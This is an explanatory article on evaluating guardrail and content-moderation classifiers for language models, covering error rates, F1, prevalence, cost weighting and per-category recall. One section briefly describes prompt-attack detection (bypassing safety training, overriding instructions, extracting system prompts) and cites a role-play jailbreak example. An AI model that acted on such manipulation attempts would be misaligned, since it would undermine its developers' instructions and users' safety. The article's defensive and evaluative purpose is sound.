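# Comparing guardrail and content-moderation classifiers for language models: balanced test sets, separate error rates and the limits of a single safety score

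## What guardrail classifiers do and how they are scored

A guardrail classifier is a model or service that labels a prompt, a reply or a user's post as allowed or not allowed under a policy. It runs alongside the large language model that answers the user, and the surrounding software acts on the label, for example by blocking the message, sending it to a human reviewer or only logging it. Companies that deploy chatbots download or rent these classifiers, often using published scores to choose among them. There is no common standard for testing them, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers tested.

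### Before the model, after it, or on a user's post

A guardrail classifier can check the prompt, the reply or both. Checking the prompt can stop a harmful request before the larger language model uses any computing on it. Checking the reply can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card (a maker's data sheet) for Meta's 2025 guard, filtering only the replies gives the language model a chance to answer a bad prompt well, which filtering the prompts removes. In some of Meta's internal tests, prompt filtering reduced safety violations more than reply filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

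A classifier can correctly give a prompt and its reply different labels. In an example from Qwen, Alibaba's model group, a user asks how to make a bomb and the chatbot declines. Qwen's classifier, Qwen3Guard, labels the prompt unsafe and the reply safe, and marks the reply as a refusal. With some classifiers, a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's moderation service. A test of reply filtering therefore needs separate labels for the replies.

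Accuracy in one position is also a poor guide to accuracy in another. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, final replies, and the reasoning traces that some language models write before they reply. Fourteen of the 18 did best on prompts and worst on reasoning traces. For example, WildGuard, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had an F1 (a combined accuracy score, defined below) of 86% on prompts, 70% on final replies and 60% on traces. The Artificial Analysis comparison covers only prompts, so its ranking is not evidence of how well the models filter replies.

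Classifiers also screen what people write to each other. Azure AI Content Safety, for instance, analyses both user-generated and AI-generated content, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Note*. A harmful prompt is usually a request, while a harmful post is itself the abuse or threat, so a classifier that is good at spotting requests for bomb instructions may be mediocre at spotting harassment.

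### Labels, scores and severity levels

The simplest output is a label. Llama Guard 4 generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the codes of the categories the text violates. For a question about bomb-making, Meta's sample output is "unsafe" and "S9", its code for indiscriminate weapons. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. The deployer decides how to treat that label. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

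Other classifiers return numerical scores. OpenAI's service returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not.

These scores measure the model's confidence that a category applies, which is different from the severity of the content. For example, a classifier can be nearly certain that a mild insult is an insult. The two are easy to confuse because vendors use similar terms for both. Microsoft grades the severity of content in four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high. Bedrock Guardrails, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses the levels none, low, medium and high for confidence, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock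 Guardrails*. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* also documents a check that returns a "severityScore" from 0 to 1, but defines it as the strength of the match to a category.

Even a classifier that writes words can yield a number. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for Meta's previous guard, gives the recipe: take the probability that the model assigns to its first output token (a word or word fragment) and treat it as the probability of "unsafe". The French company Mistral built its classifier Shieldstral around a similar idea. The model faces a yes-or-no question about a piece of content, and Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, compute the score from the raw values z that the model gives to the two possible answers:

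s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the two values are equal, s is 0.5. If "yes" leads by 1, s is about 0.73.

A threshold turns a score into a decision, and any score above it counts as a flag. Shieldstral's default threshold is 0.5. Graded levels work the same way. According to Microsoft, Azure's default text filter acts on anything of medium severity or above. On Bedrock the deployer sets a "filter strength", and a lower strength requires higher confidence to block content. Low strength blocks only content the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence, while high strength blocks content rated harmful with low confidence or above.

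### Open weights, hosted services and written policies

Published comparisons mix three kinds of classifier. One kind is the open-weight guard model, which anyone can download and run, subject to a licence. Evaluators can keep a fixed copy of such a model and repeat the test later. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Both date from 2025, and evaluators were still testing them in the summer of 2026. IBM's Granite Guardian has since reached version 4.1, and NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety in June 2026.

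With a hosted moderation API, a company runs the classifier and customers can only send it content and read the result. The main examples here are OpenAI's omni-moderation, Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. The model behind such a service may be older than customers suppose. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still lists a September 2024 model as the one in use. The model may also change, as OpenAI plans continuous upgrades and tells customers who build their own rules on the category scores that they may need to recalibrate those rules.

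A policy-taking classifier receives the policy as text each time it runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, available with 20 or 120 billion parameters, takes the policy as its system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) and reasons about the content before giving a verdict. Shieldstral, announced in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026), takes a plain-language question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and answers with a single token, so it takes less compute to run. In Mistral's own test of how well classifiers follow unfamiliar category definitions, though, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored higher, with an F1 of 94.1% against Shieldstral's 91.3%.

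NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives an example of how a written policy can change a classifier's verdict. A user asks for guidance on dietary supplements to lower cholesterol. The model labels the prompt unsafe under its default policy but safe under a custom policy that expressly permits general health advice. Each verdict follows from the policy applied, so a test set that includes this prompt needs a stated policy.

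The three kinds overlap a good deal. Nemotron 3.5, Shieldstral and Granite Guardian 4.1 have downloadable weights and also accept the user's own criteria, and Alibaba sells a hosted service built on Qwen3Guard. Calvi and colleagues list eleven guard models, including their own. Five let the operator change the policy at the time of use. The other six apply a fixed taxonomy, a set list of harm categories with definitions, and these lists differ between makers.

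### Content moderation, prompt attacks and personal data

Vendors sell tools for three different tasks as guardrails. Content moderation detects harmful text and identifies the category of harm. Prompt-injection detection looks for text meant to take control of the language model. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers attempts to bypass a model's safety training, override the developer's instructions and extract confidential material such as the system prompt. Personal-data detection looks for data such as e-mail addresses and card numbers.

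These questions can have different right answers for the same text. In one of IBM's examples for Granite Guardian, a prompt tells the chatbot to play a bad doctor who always makes mean comments, then asks it to diagnose a headache. The classifier flags the prompt as a jailbreak (an attempt to manipulate the model out of its normal behaviour), though the question about the headache is harmless. A customer who types in their own social security number has done nothing harmful, but a personal-data detector should find the number. Someone who asks for a stranger's home address is seeking help with a privacy violation, but the message may contain no personal data.

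The form of the output also differs. AWS's Bedrock checks return a score per category for content and prompt attacks. For personal data, they return each item found with its start and end position in the text, so that software can mask it. This kind of detector can find the right item but get its boundaries wrong, an error that a classifier giving a yes-or-no verdict on a whole message can't make.

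Vendors group these tasks differently. Meta refers users to a separate model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, for prompt attacks. Qwen3Guard includes jailbreaks among its harm categories, but only for prompts. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists prompt attacks as a content-filter category alongside hate and violence. An average score across everything a product detects may therefore combine two tasks for one vendor and cover only one for another.

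### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Whatever a classifier returns, most comparisons reduce it to flagged or not flagged and check it against a label that the evaluator treats as correct. Four outcomes are possible. Suppose a test set has 200 items, 100 harmful and 100 safe, and a classifier produces these results (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
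| Harmful items | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Safe items | 10 (false positives, or false alarms) | 90 (true negatives) | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

All the usual measures come from this table:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of harmful items flagged | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| Miss rate | share of harmful items not flagged | 20 / 100 | 0.20 |
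| False-alarm rate | share of safe items flagged | 10 / 100 | 0.10 |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 80 / 90 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | share of all items judged correctly | 170 / 200 | 0.85 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 160 / 190 | 0.84 |

The names for these rates vary. Wu and colleagues call the miss rate the "false negative rate" and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate." Artificial Analysis reports specificity, the share of safe items that the classifier lets through. Specificity equals 1 minus the false-alarm rate, so it is 0.90 here.

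Recall and miss rate use only the harmful row of the first table, and the false-alarm rate uses only the safe row. Precision, accuracy and F1 use both rows, so they change with prevalence (the share of items that are harmful) even when the classifier's error rates on harmful and safe items stay the same.

Accuracy can make a useless classifier look better than it is. When Calvi and colleagues ran the base model for Shieldstral before any safety training, it never flagged anything. Its recall was zero, but its accuracy was 37.8% because it was correct on every safe item.

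F1 avoids that particular trap. Its formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

With the figures above, F1 is 160 / (160 + 10 + 20). This calculation leaves out the 90 true negatives, so F1 gives no direct credit for leaving safe content unflagged. A classifier that flagged all 200 items would have a surprisingly high F1 of 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

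In the TRACE benchmark, 45% of the final replies are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every reply would earn an F1 of about 62%. Llama Guard 4 scored 63%, though TRACE applies its own risk categories rather than Meta's. A classifier that misses a lot of harm but rarely blocks a safe reply can get the same score, so the F1 alone does not show whether Llama Guard 4 is any better than flagging everything.

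Moving the threshold produces the same ambiguity within a single classifier. Suppose the results above came from a threshold of 0.5, and the evaluator tries a higher and a lower one:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 26 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

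The three settings tie on F1, but a deployer would hardly regard them as equal. If one miss does as much damage as ten false alarms, the total damage, measured in false alarms, is 262 at the highest threshold, 210 at the middle one and 106 at the lowest, so the lowest is clearly best. If one false alarm does as much damage as three misses, the totals, measured in misses, are 32, 50 and 86, so the order reverses.

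Artificial Analysis lists clinical tools and child safety among the uses where a single miss can be unacceptable, and consumer chat and creative tools among those where blocking legitimate users is the greater worry. It concludes that there is no single best guardrail. It is therefore more useful to compare how often classifiers make errors that are serious for a given deployer, on the content that deployer receives, than to look for the highest score.

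## Missed harm, false alarms and how common harm is

Published tests show the same pattern as the invented figures above. Classifiers with similar scores make opposite errors, some missing more harmful content and others raising more false alarms. The more useful classifier depends on how common harmful content is and how serious each kind of error is.

### Similar scores, opposite errors

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five hosted moderation APIs that detect hate speech: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Amazon Comprehend and Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The team ran about five million queries using four public datasets, which they balanced between hateful and harmless texts.

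One of the four is ToxiGen, a collection of partly machine-written statements about social groups, in which the hateful ones mostly avoid slurs. Google's service judged 62.7% of these statements correctly and Perspective 61.6%. Google flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones, while Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A forum operator comparing only their accuracy would not have seen this difference.

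The arithmetic behind this is simple. When half the items are harmful,

accuracy = 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate) / 2

so accuracy depends only on the sum of the two rates. Google's add up to 74.6% and Perspective's to 76.6%. A classifier with no false alarms and a 75% miss rate would have an accuracy of 62.5%, and so would one with the two rates the other way round.

The same services performed very differently on Civil Comments, a set of longer, human-written comments in which the hate is mostly explicit. The table leaves out OpenAI because its reported accuracy on ToxiGen is inconsistent with its reported error rates.

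| Service | ToxiGen: accuracy | False alarms | Misses | Civil Comments: accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 70.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% | 92.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 62.7% | 39.1% | 35.5% | 69.9% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 59.8% | 16.4% | 63.9% | 75.8% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Perspective | 61.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 87.8% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

Amazon's false-alarm rate hardly changed between the two datasets, but its miss rate was more than six times as high on ToxiGen. A buyer therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on one kind of content will hold on another. Error rates can also vary a lot within one dataset. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the statements were toxic, so at least 185 of the flags were false alarms.

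Perspective missed some hateful statements in ToxiGen partly because of its threshold. Hartmann and colleagues also report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, compared with 65.0% for Google, so its scores separated hateful from harmless statements much better than one would expect from its accuracy.

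The queries ran from March to August 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what a customer would get today. OpenAI has since replaced its model with one dated September 2024. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety is a different product from the Azure Content Moderator in the audit. Perspective was still among the detectors in a 2026 study of hate speech on Twitter, discussed below. The services' performance may also vary over time, according to the audit. The results are still useful as evidence of how far error rates can differ when accuracy is similar.

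In July 2026, Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, found a similar divergence across a wider range of harms. The benchmark takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven public datasets, about half of them harmful, and gives every system the same items. The datasets cover quite different material:

- BeaverTails has prompts paired with replies.
- XSTest has harmless prompts that sound dangerous, along with harmful counterparts.
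- Ethics has descriptions of moral and immoral actions.
- WildGuard includes prompts written to get around a model's safety training.
- Aegis has prompts and conversations labelled under a detailed list of harms.
- ToxiChat has offensive and inoffensive dialogue.
- ToxiGen has the statements about social groups described above.

Hu keeps each dataset's own labels and converts them to "flag" or "do not flag". As a check, two language models from different companies relabelled 150 items without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with the converted labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.89 and 0.87, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis. An error rate pooled over the seven datasets therefore combines several definitions of harm, some less clear-cut than others.

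Most of the systems are general-purpose language models, which Hu prompted to act as moderators. Five of them show the range:

| System | F1 (mean of both classes) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.863 | 0.186 | 0.087 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.853 | 0.097 | 0.194 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.843 | 0.057 | 0.249 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 0.098 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.443 | 0.848 | 0.077 |

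The first three are within two points of each other on F1, but their miss rates range from 8.7% to 24.9%. Qwen2.5-32B has the fewest misses of the three but more than three times as many false alarms as gpt-4.1-mini.

Hu's F1 differs from the one defined earlier because it averages two F1 scores, one with harmful items as the class to find and one with safe items. It therefore gives some credit for leaving safe content alone. The three systems would score about 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83 on the ordinary F1, calculated from the same error rates. Readers comparing F1 scores from two publications need to know which version each one uses.

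All three systems are outside Hu's main ranking. Qwen2.5-32B ran with a single random seed and with different numerical precision on different datasets, and each OpenAI model had a single run. This makes the exact order at the top uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap in miss rates. For the models Hu ran with three seeds, the standard deviation of either error rate was at most 0.012.

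Separate error rates can also show when one system is better than another regardless of how the two errors are weighted. On this test set, OLMo-2-7B and gpt-5.4-mini have practically the same false-alarm rate, but OLMo misses 54% of harmful items and gpt-5.4-mini misses 19%, so no weighting would favour OLMo. Choosing between gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-32B involves a trade-off because each has a lower rate for one type of error.

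Hu also tested four guard models built for moderation on six of the benchmark's datasets, leaving out Ethics because the models aren't designed to judge whether an action is moral. Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%. For Google's ShieldGemma, the rates were 3.8% and 50.2%, but its policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are on content it wasn't designed to catch. WildGuard (13.1% and 10.9%) and Aegis (18.7% and 16.7%) had more even rates, but both were trained on data that overlaps with the test datasets of the same name, which probably lowers their error rates.

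### How prevalence changes precision and F1

A short calculation shows how strongly precision depends on prevalence. Let r be recall, f the false-alarm rate and π the prevalence, and suppose N messages arrive. Of these, πN are harmful and the classifier flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are safe, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the harmful share of all the flags, and N cancels:

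precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate applies to a very large number of safe messages. Putting this precision into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π) + π)

Consider two invented classifiers. Classifier A has a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15. Classifier B has a recall of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Their error rates stay fixed, and only the prevalence changes:

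| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

On a balanced test set, A scores higher than B, 0.90 to 0.85. When only 5% of examples are harmful, A scores much lower, 0.40 to 0.70. The ranking changes when about 32% of examples are harmful, so two evaluators could test the same pair on equally good data and publish opposite rankings just because one test set was 50% harmful and the other 20%.

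Out of 10,000 messages at 5% prevalence, 500 are harmful and 9,500 are safe. A catches 475 of the harmful messages and raises 1,425 false alarms, while B catches 375 and raises 190. B has the better F1 but misses 100 more harmful messages, so some deployers would prefer A.

Summary measures that use every threshold can also depend on how common harm is in the test set. OpenAI's information for developers reports AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for each category of its moderation model, with values from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A classifier that assigned scores at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the category's prevalence in the test set. The document does not give these prevalences, so part of the gap between 0.637 and 0.950 could come from differences in prevalence. AUC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares harmful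 items with safe ones in pairs.

### What a balanced test set can and cannot measure

A balanced test set is still a sensible way to measure the error rates themselves, because it has plenty of both harmful and safe items. If 5% of real messages are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 harmful ones, compared with 500 in a balanced set of the same size. Fifty is a small number for measuring recall, and dividing them by type of harm leaves even fewer in each group.

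The precision and F1 measured on that set, however, apply only at a prevalence of 50%. To estimate them for real traffic, the evaluator can reweight the items. Each harmful item gets a weight equal to the real prevalence divided by the prevalence in the test set, and each safe item gets the corresponding ratio for safe content. For a balanced test set and a real prevalence of 5%, the weights are

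- harmful items: 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1
- safe items: 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

The worked example in the previous section had 80 true positives and 10 false positives, so its precision was 0.89. After reweighting, these counts become 8 and 19, and precision falls to 8 / 27, or 0.30. The precision formula gives the same answer with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

Reweighting corrects the proportions of harmful and safe items, but it doesn't make the items themselves representative. It assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates on real messages as on test messages. Test builders often have good reasons to choose items that break this assumption. XSTest's harmless prompts are designed to sound dangerous, so a classifier will probably raise more false alarms on them than on ordinary requests for recipes or spreadsheet help. By contrast, for their overall results on Civil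 Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues kept only items that all annotators had labelled the same way. This removes many borderline cases and probably makes every service look better than it would on live posts.

At low prevalence, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate has a large effect on precision. At 1% prevalence, B's precision is 0.27 if its false-alarm rate is 2%, but 0.20 if the rate is 3%. A one-point error in recall would barely change B's precision.

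The real prevalence has to come from somewhere too. A deployer could try to infer it from the share of messages that the classifier flags. Call that share q. Since q = rπ + f(1 − π), it follows that

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

If B flags 5.65% of messages, the estimated prevalence is (0.0565 − 0.02) / (0.75 − 0.02), or 5%. When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort this estimate, because most flags are then false alarms. At a true prevalence of 1%, B flags about 2.7% of messages. An evaluator who thought B's false-alarm rate was 3% instead of 2% would calculate a negative prevalence. Labelling a random sample of real messages avoids this problem but requires reading many harmless ones.

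### Putting a price on each error

The earlier threshold example added up the damage from misses and false alarms. Hu turns the same idea into an average cost per message, which also takes account of prevalence:

R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss

FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss, so R is measured in false alarms. The first term is the share of all messages that are safe but flagged. The second is the share that are harmful but missed, multiplied by λ.

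Hu applies the formula to the six open-weight general-purpose models at five prevalences from 1% to 50%, counting a miss as 1, 5 or 10 times as bad as a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error at 1% prevalence for all three weightings, and at 5% and 10% when misses and false alarms count equally. Qwen2.5-32B does best in almost all the other combinations. Gemma-2-9B, which leads the main ranking on F1, does best in only one of the 15 combinations, where half the content is harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm.

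OLMo does well at low prevalence despite missing 54% of harmful items, because it has the lowest false-alarm rate of the six and false alarms account for most of the expected loss when harmful content is rare. But the comparison omits the option of having no classifier. Flagging nothing produces no false alarms and misses everything, so its expected loss is πλ. At a prevalence (π) of 5% and a ratio (λ) of 1, that is 0.05, compared with 0.12 for OLMo. Every other system in the benchmark, including the guard models, also exceeds 0.05. The lowest is ShieldGemma, at about 0.06.

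It would be wrong to conclude that moderation is pointless at 5% prevalence. The result follows from setting λ to 1, which treats letting through instructions for a bomb as no worse than blocking a harmless question. Few deployers believe that. A higher ratio changes both the case for having a classifier and the choice of which one. These are the costs at 5% prevalence, calculated from Hu's error rates:

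| System | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0.050 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.303 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.102 | 0.141 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.264 |

If one missed harm counts as much as 5 false alarms, all three models do better than no classifier, and gpt-4.1-mini has the lowest weighted error. If it counts as much as 20, the order of the models reverses, and Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error despite its many false alarms. The three models' F1 scores are within two points of each other.

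Because the ratio matters so much, it helps to know the value at which a decision changes. Setting R below πλ and rearranging shows that a classifier beats flagging nothing when

λ > (1 − π)f / (πr)

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms for each harmful message caught. At 5% prevalence, it is 1.4 for gpt-4.1-mini, 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. A deployer who can't set λ exactly may still be able to judge whether catching one harmful message is worth four false alarms.

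The same reasoning applies to choosing between two classifiers. At 5% prevalence, the invented classifier A catches 100 more harmful messages per 10,000 than B and raises 1,235 more false alarms, or 12.35 for each additional catch. A is the better choice if one missed harmful message is worse than 12.35 false alarms. At 50% prevalence, A raises only 0.65 more false alarms for each additional catch.

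The loss from a false alarm also depends on what the software does with a flag. If it blocks the message, a legitimate user gets no answer. If it sends the message to a reviewer, a false alarm takes only a minute or two of paid time, so λ, the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm, is larger even though a miss does the same damage. This ratio will usually differ between harm categories as well. Using a single λ for everything from mild insults to child abuse is convenient, but a deployer with very uneven risks should calculate the loss for each category before adding them up.

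### What happens on real traffic

Developers rarely publish results from live use of their classifiers, but OpenAI did so in November 2026 for a new classifier that detects child sexual abuse material in images. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers offline evaluation, on a prepared test set, separately from online evaluation, and includes a section on how to interpret precision online.

*OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's new CSAM classifier on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, as expected when the number of correct flags stays the same and total flags fall to 52%, since precision then rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52,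 or about 1.9. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 with about the same 100 among them, and reviewers would have about 480 fewer harmless images to look at.

This is a good way to compare two classifiers, because both run on the same traffic, with the same prevalence of abuse. It gives little information about how much abuse both miss, because people review only the images that at least one classifier flags.

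Results from companies that tried the classifier early can't be compared directly because each company reported a different measure. At fal, which hosts image-generation models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is precision, but only for the highest scores and at fal's own prevalence. SafetyKit reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's ban rules as well as on the classifier.

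Measuring how often a classifier misses harm requires images whose correct labels are known. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that, on such a set, the classifier's main signal missed 38.7% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other racial groups reported. Precision in live use could look excellent despite this gap. Rodriguez and colleagues add that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so there is no way to tell whether their products do better.

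For text, the best evidence comes from researchers who labelled a representative sample of posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, and had three people label each one. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. At that rate, an evaluator would have to read about 34,500 random tweets to find 100 hateful ones.

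High precision is hard for any classifier to achieve at a prevalence of 0.29%. Amazon Comprehend had the best result in the 2024 audit, with 92.2% accuracy on Civil Comments. With the same error rates at this prevalence, its precision would be about 3%, so roughly 97 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

Tonneau and colleagues tested detectors on the actual tweets. They compared Perspective with widely used open models, choosing the best for each language, and also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without giving it any examples. No threshold produced both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision.

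Rarity was only part of the reason. Many of the false alarms were tweets that used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group, and these made up 38% of the top 0.5% by hate score. Others quoted or mentioned hateful language without endorsing it. Tonneau and colleagues note that content that is offensive but not hateful is much more common on the platform than in curated benchmarks. Reweighting fails in this case because the safe items in the benchmark are easier to classify than the safe items in the traffic.

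The detectors were much better at ranking. About half of all hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets with average prevalence, roughly 2,900 would be hateful, and the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets would contain about 1,450 of them. Flagging those 32,000 would give a recall of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. These rates would produce a precision of 0.94 on a balanced test set, but on the platform only about one flag in 22 would be correct.

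Most platforms could not defend deleting all 32,000 tweets automatically, but sending them to human reviewers might be justified. Reviewers would check about 21 non-hateful tweets for each hateful one they found, which is worthwhile if leaving the hateful tweet up does more damage than those 21 reviews cost. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a similar system, in which reviewers start with tweets that combine a high hate score with high early engagement. With the numbers of moderators Twitter had reported, the simulated system prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate on average across six languages. The researchers estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

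## How an overall score hides differences between harm categories

A single recall figure combines every kind of harm in a test set. A recall of 0.60 could come from a classifier that catches 60% of threats, 60% of slurs and 60% of messages about suicide, or from one that catches nearly all the slurs and little else. Changing the mix of test items can also change the figure, even when the classifier stays the same.

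### The weights inside overall recall

Suppose each harmful item in a test set belongs to exactly one category. Category c has n_c of the n harmful items, and the classifier catches a share r_c of them, which makes n_c × r_c catches. Adding up the catches and dividing by n gives

overall recall = Σ w_c r_c, where w_c = n_c / n

Overall recall is an average of the category recalls, weighted by each category's share of the harmful items. In this item-weighted average, every item counts equally, so large categories dominate. Whoever assembles the test set chooses the weights, often unintentionally, because a category's size tends to reflect how much data was easy to get. An equal-category average instead gives each of k categories a weight of 1/k.

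For two classifiers A and B, the gap in overall recall is

Σ w_c (r_c of A − r_c of B)

If classifier A has higher recall than classifier B in every harm category, A ranks first overall however the categories are weighted. If each has higher recall in some categories, the ranking depends on the weights, and a test builder could put either classifier first by adding enough items from the categories where it has the higher recall.

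Pooling all test items into one score can give benchmarks very unequal weights. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tests language models on five benchmarks that range from 100 prompts to 58,492 questions. Pooling them item by item would give the largest, on social bias, 59% of the weight and the smallest 0.1%. Artificial Analysis gives its three datasets equal weight, so ToxicChat doesn't dominate even though it has 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts. Equal weighting may be reasonable, but it is also a choice of weights, and it makes each of the 450 XSTest prompts count for about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt.

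### Fourteen guard models on one large benchmark

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 English items in eight categories of harm. They took the items from four public datasets and removed topics, such as cybercrime and copyright, that fell outside their definition of safety.

| Source | Harmful items | Safe items | Share of harmful items |
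|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 35,938 | 72.8% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 0 | 26.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0 | 0.4% |
| HarmBench | 103 | 0 | 0.2% |

RealToxicityPrompts consists of naturally occurring text, and its labels come from another classifier's toxicity scores. StrongREJECT and HarmBench contain requests that a chatbot should refuse, which are closer to what a guardrail classifier receives when it is placed in front of a language model. Those two datasets together make up 0.6% of the harmful items.

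For some models, overall recall hides large differences between test sets. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the HarmBench items and 93% of the StrongREJECT items but only 22% of the harmful RealToxicityPrompts items, and its overall recall was 33%. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81%, 83% and 20% of the same sets, for an overall recall of 25%. Harsh and colleagues warn that such models miss up to 75% of unsafe content, which is true on this benchmark, but the figure mostly reflects their low recall on toxic text like that in RealToxicityPrompts.

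Recall also varies widely by category, as these seven of the 14 models show:

| Category | Qwen3Guard (4B) | Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | EthicalEye | PoliteGuard | GuardReasoner | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.186 | 0.401 | 0.877 | 0.807 | 0.365 |
| Suicide, self-harm | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.416 | 0.532 | 0.923 | 0.815 | 0.613 |
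| Hate | 0.892 | 0.708 | 0.483 | 0.696 | 0.608 | 0.328 | 0.341 |
| Sexual | 0.891 | 0.830 | 0.775 | 0.403 | 0.500 | 0.297 | 0.268 |
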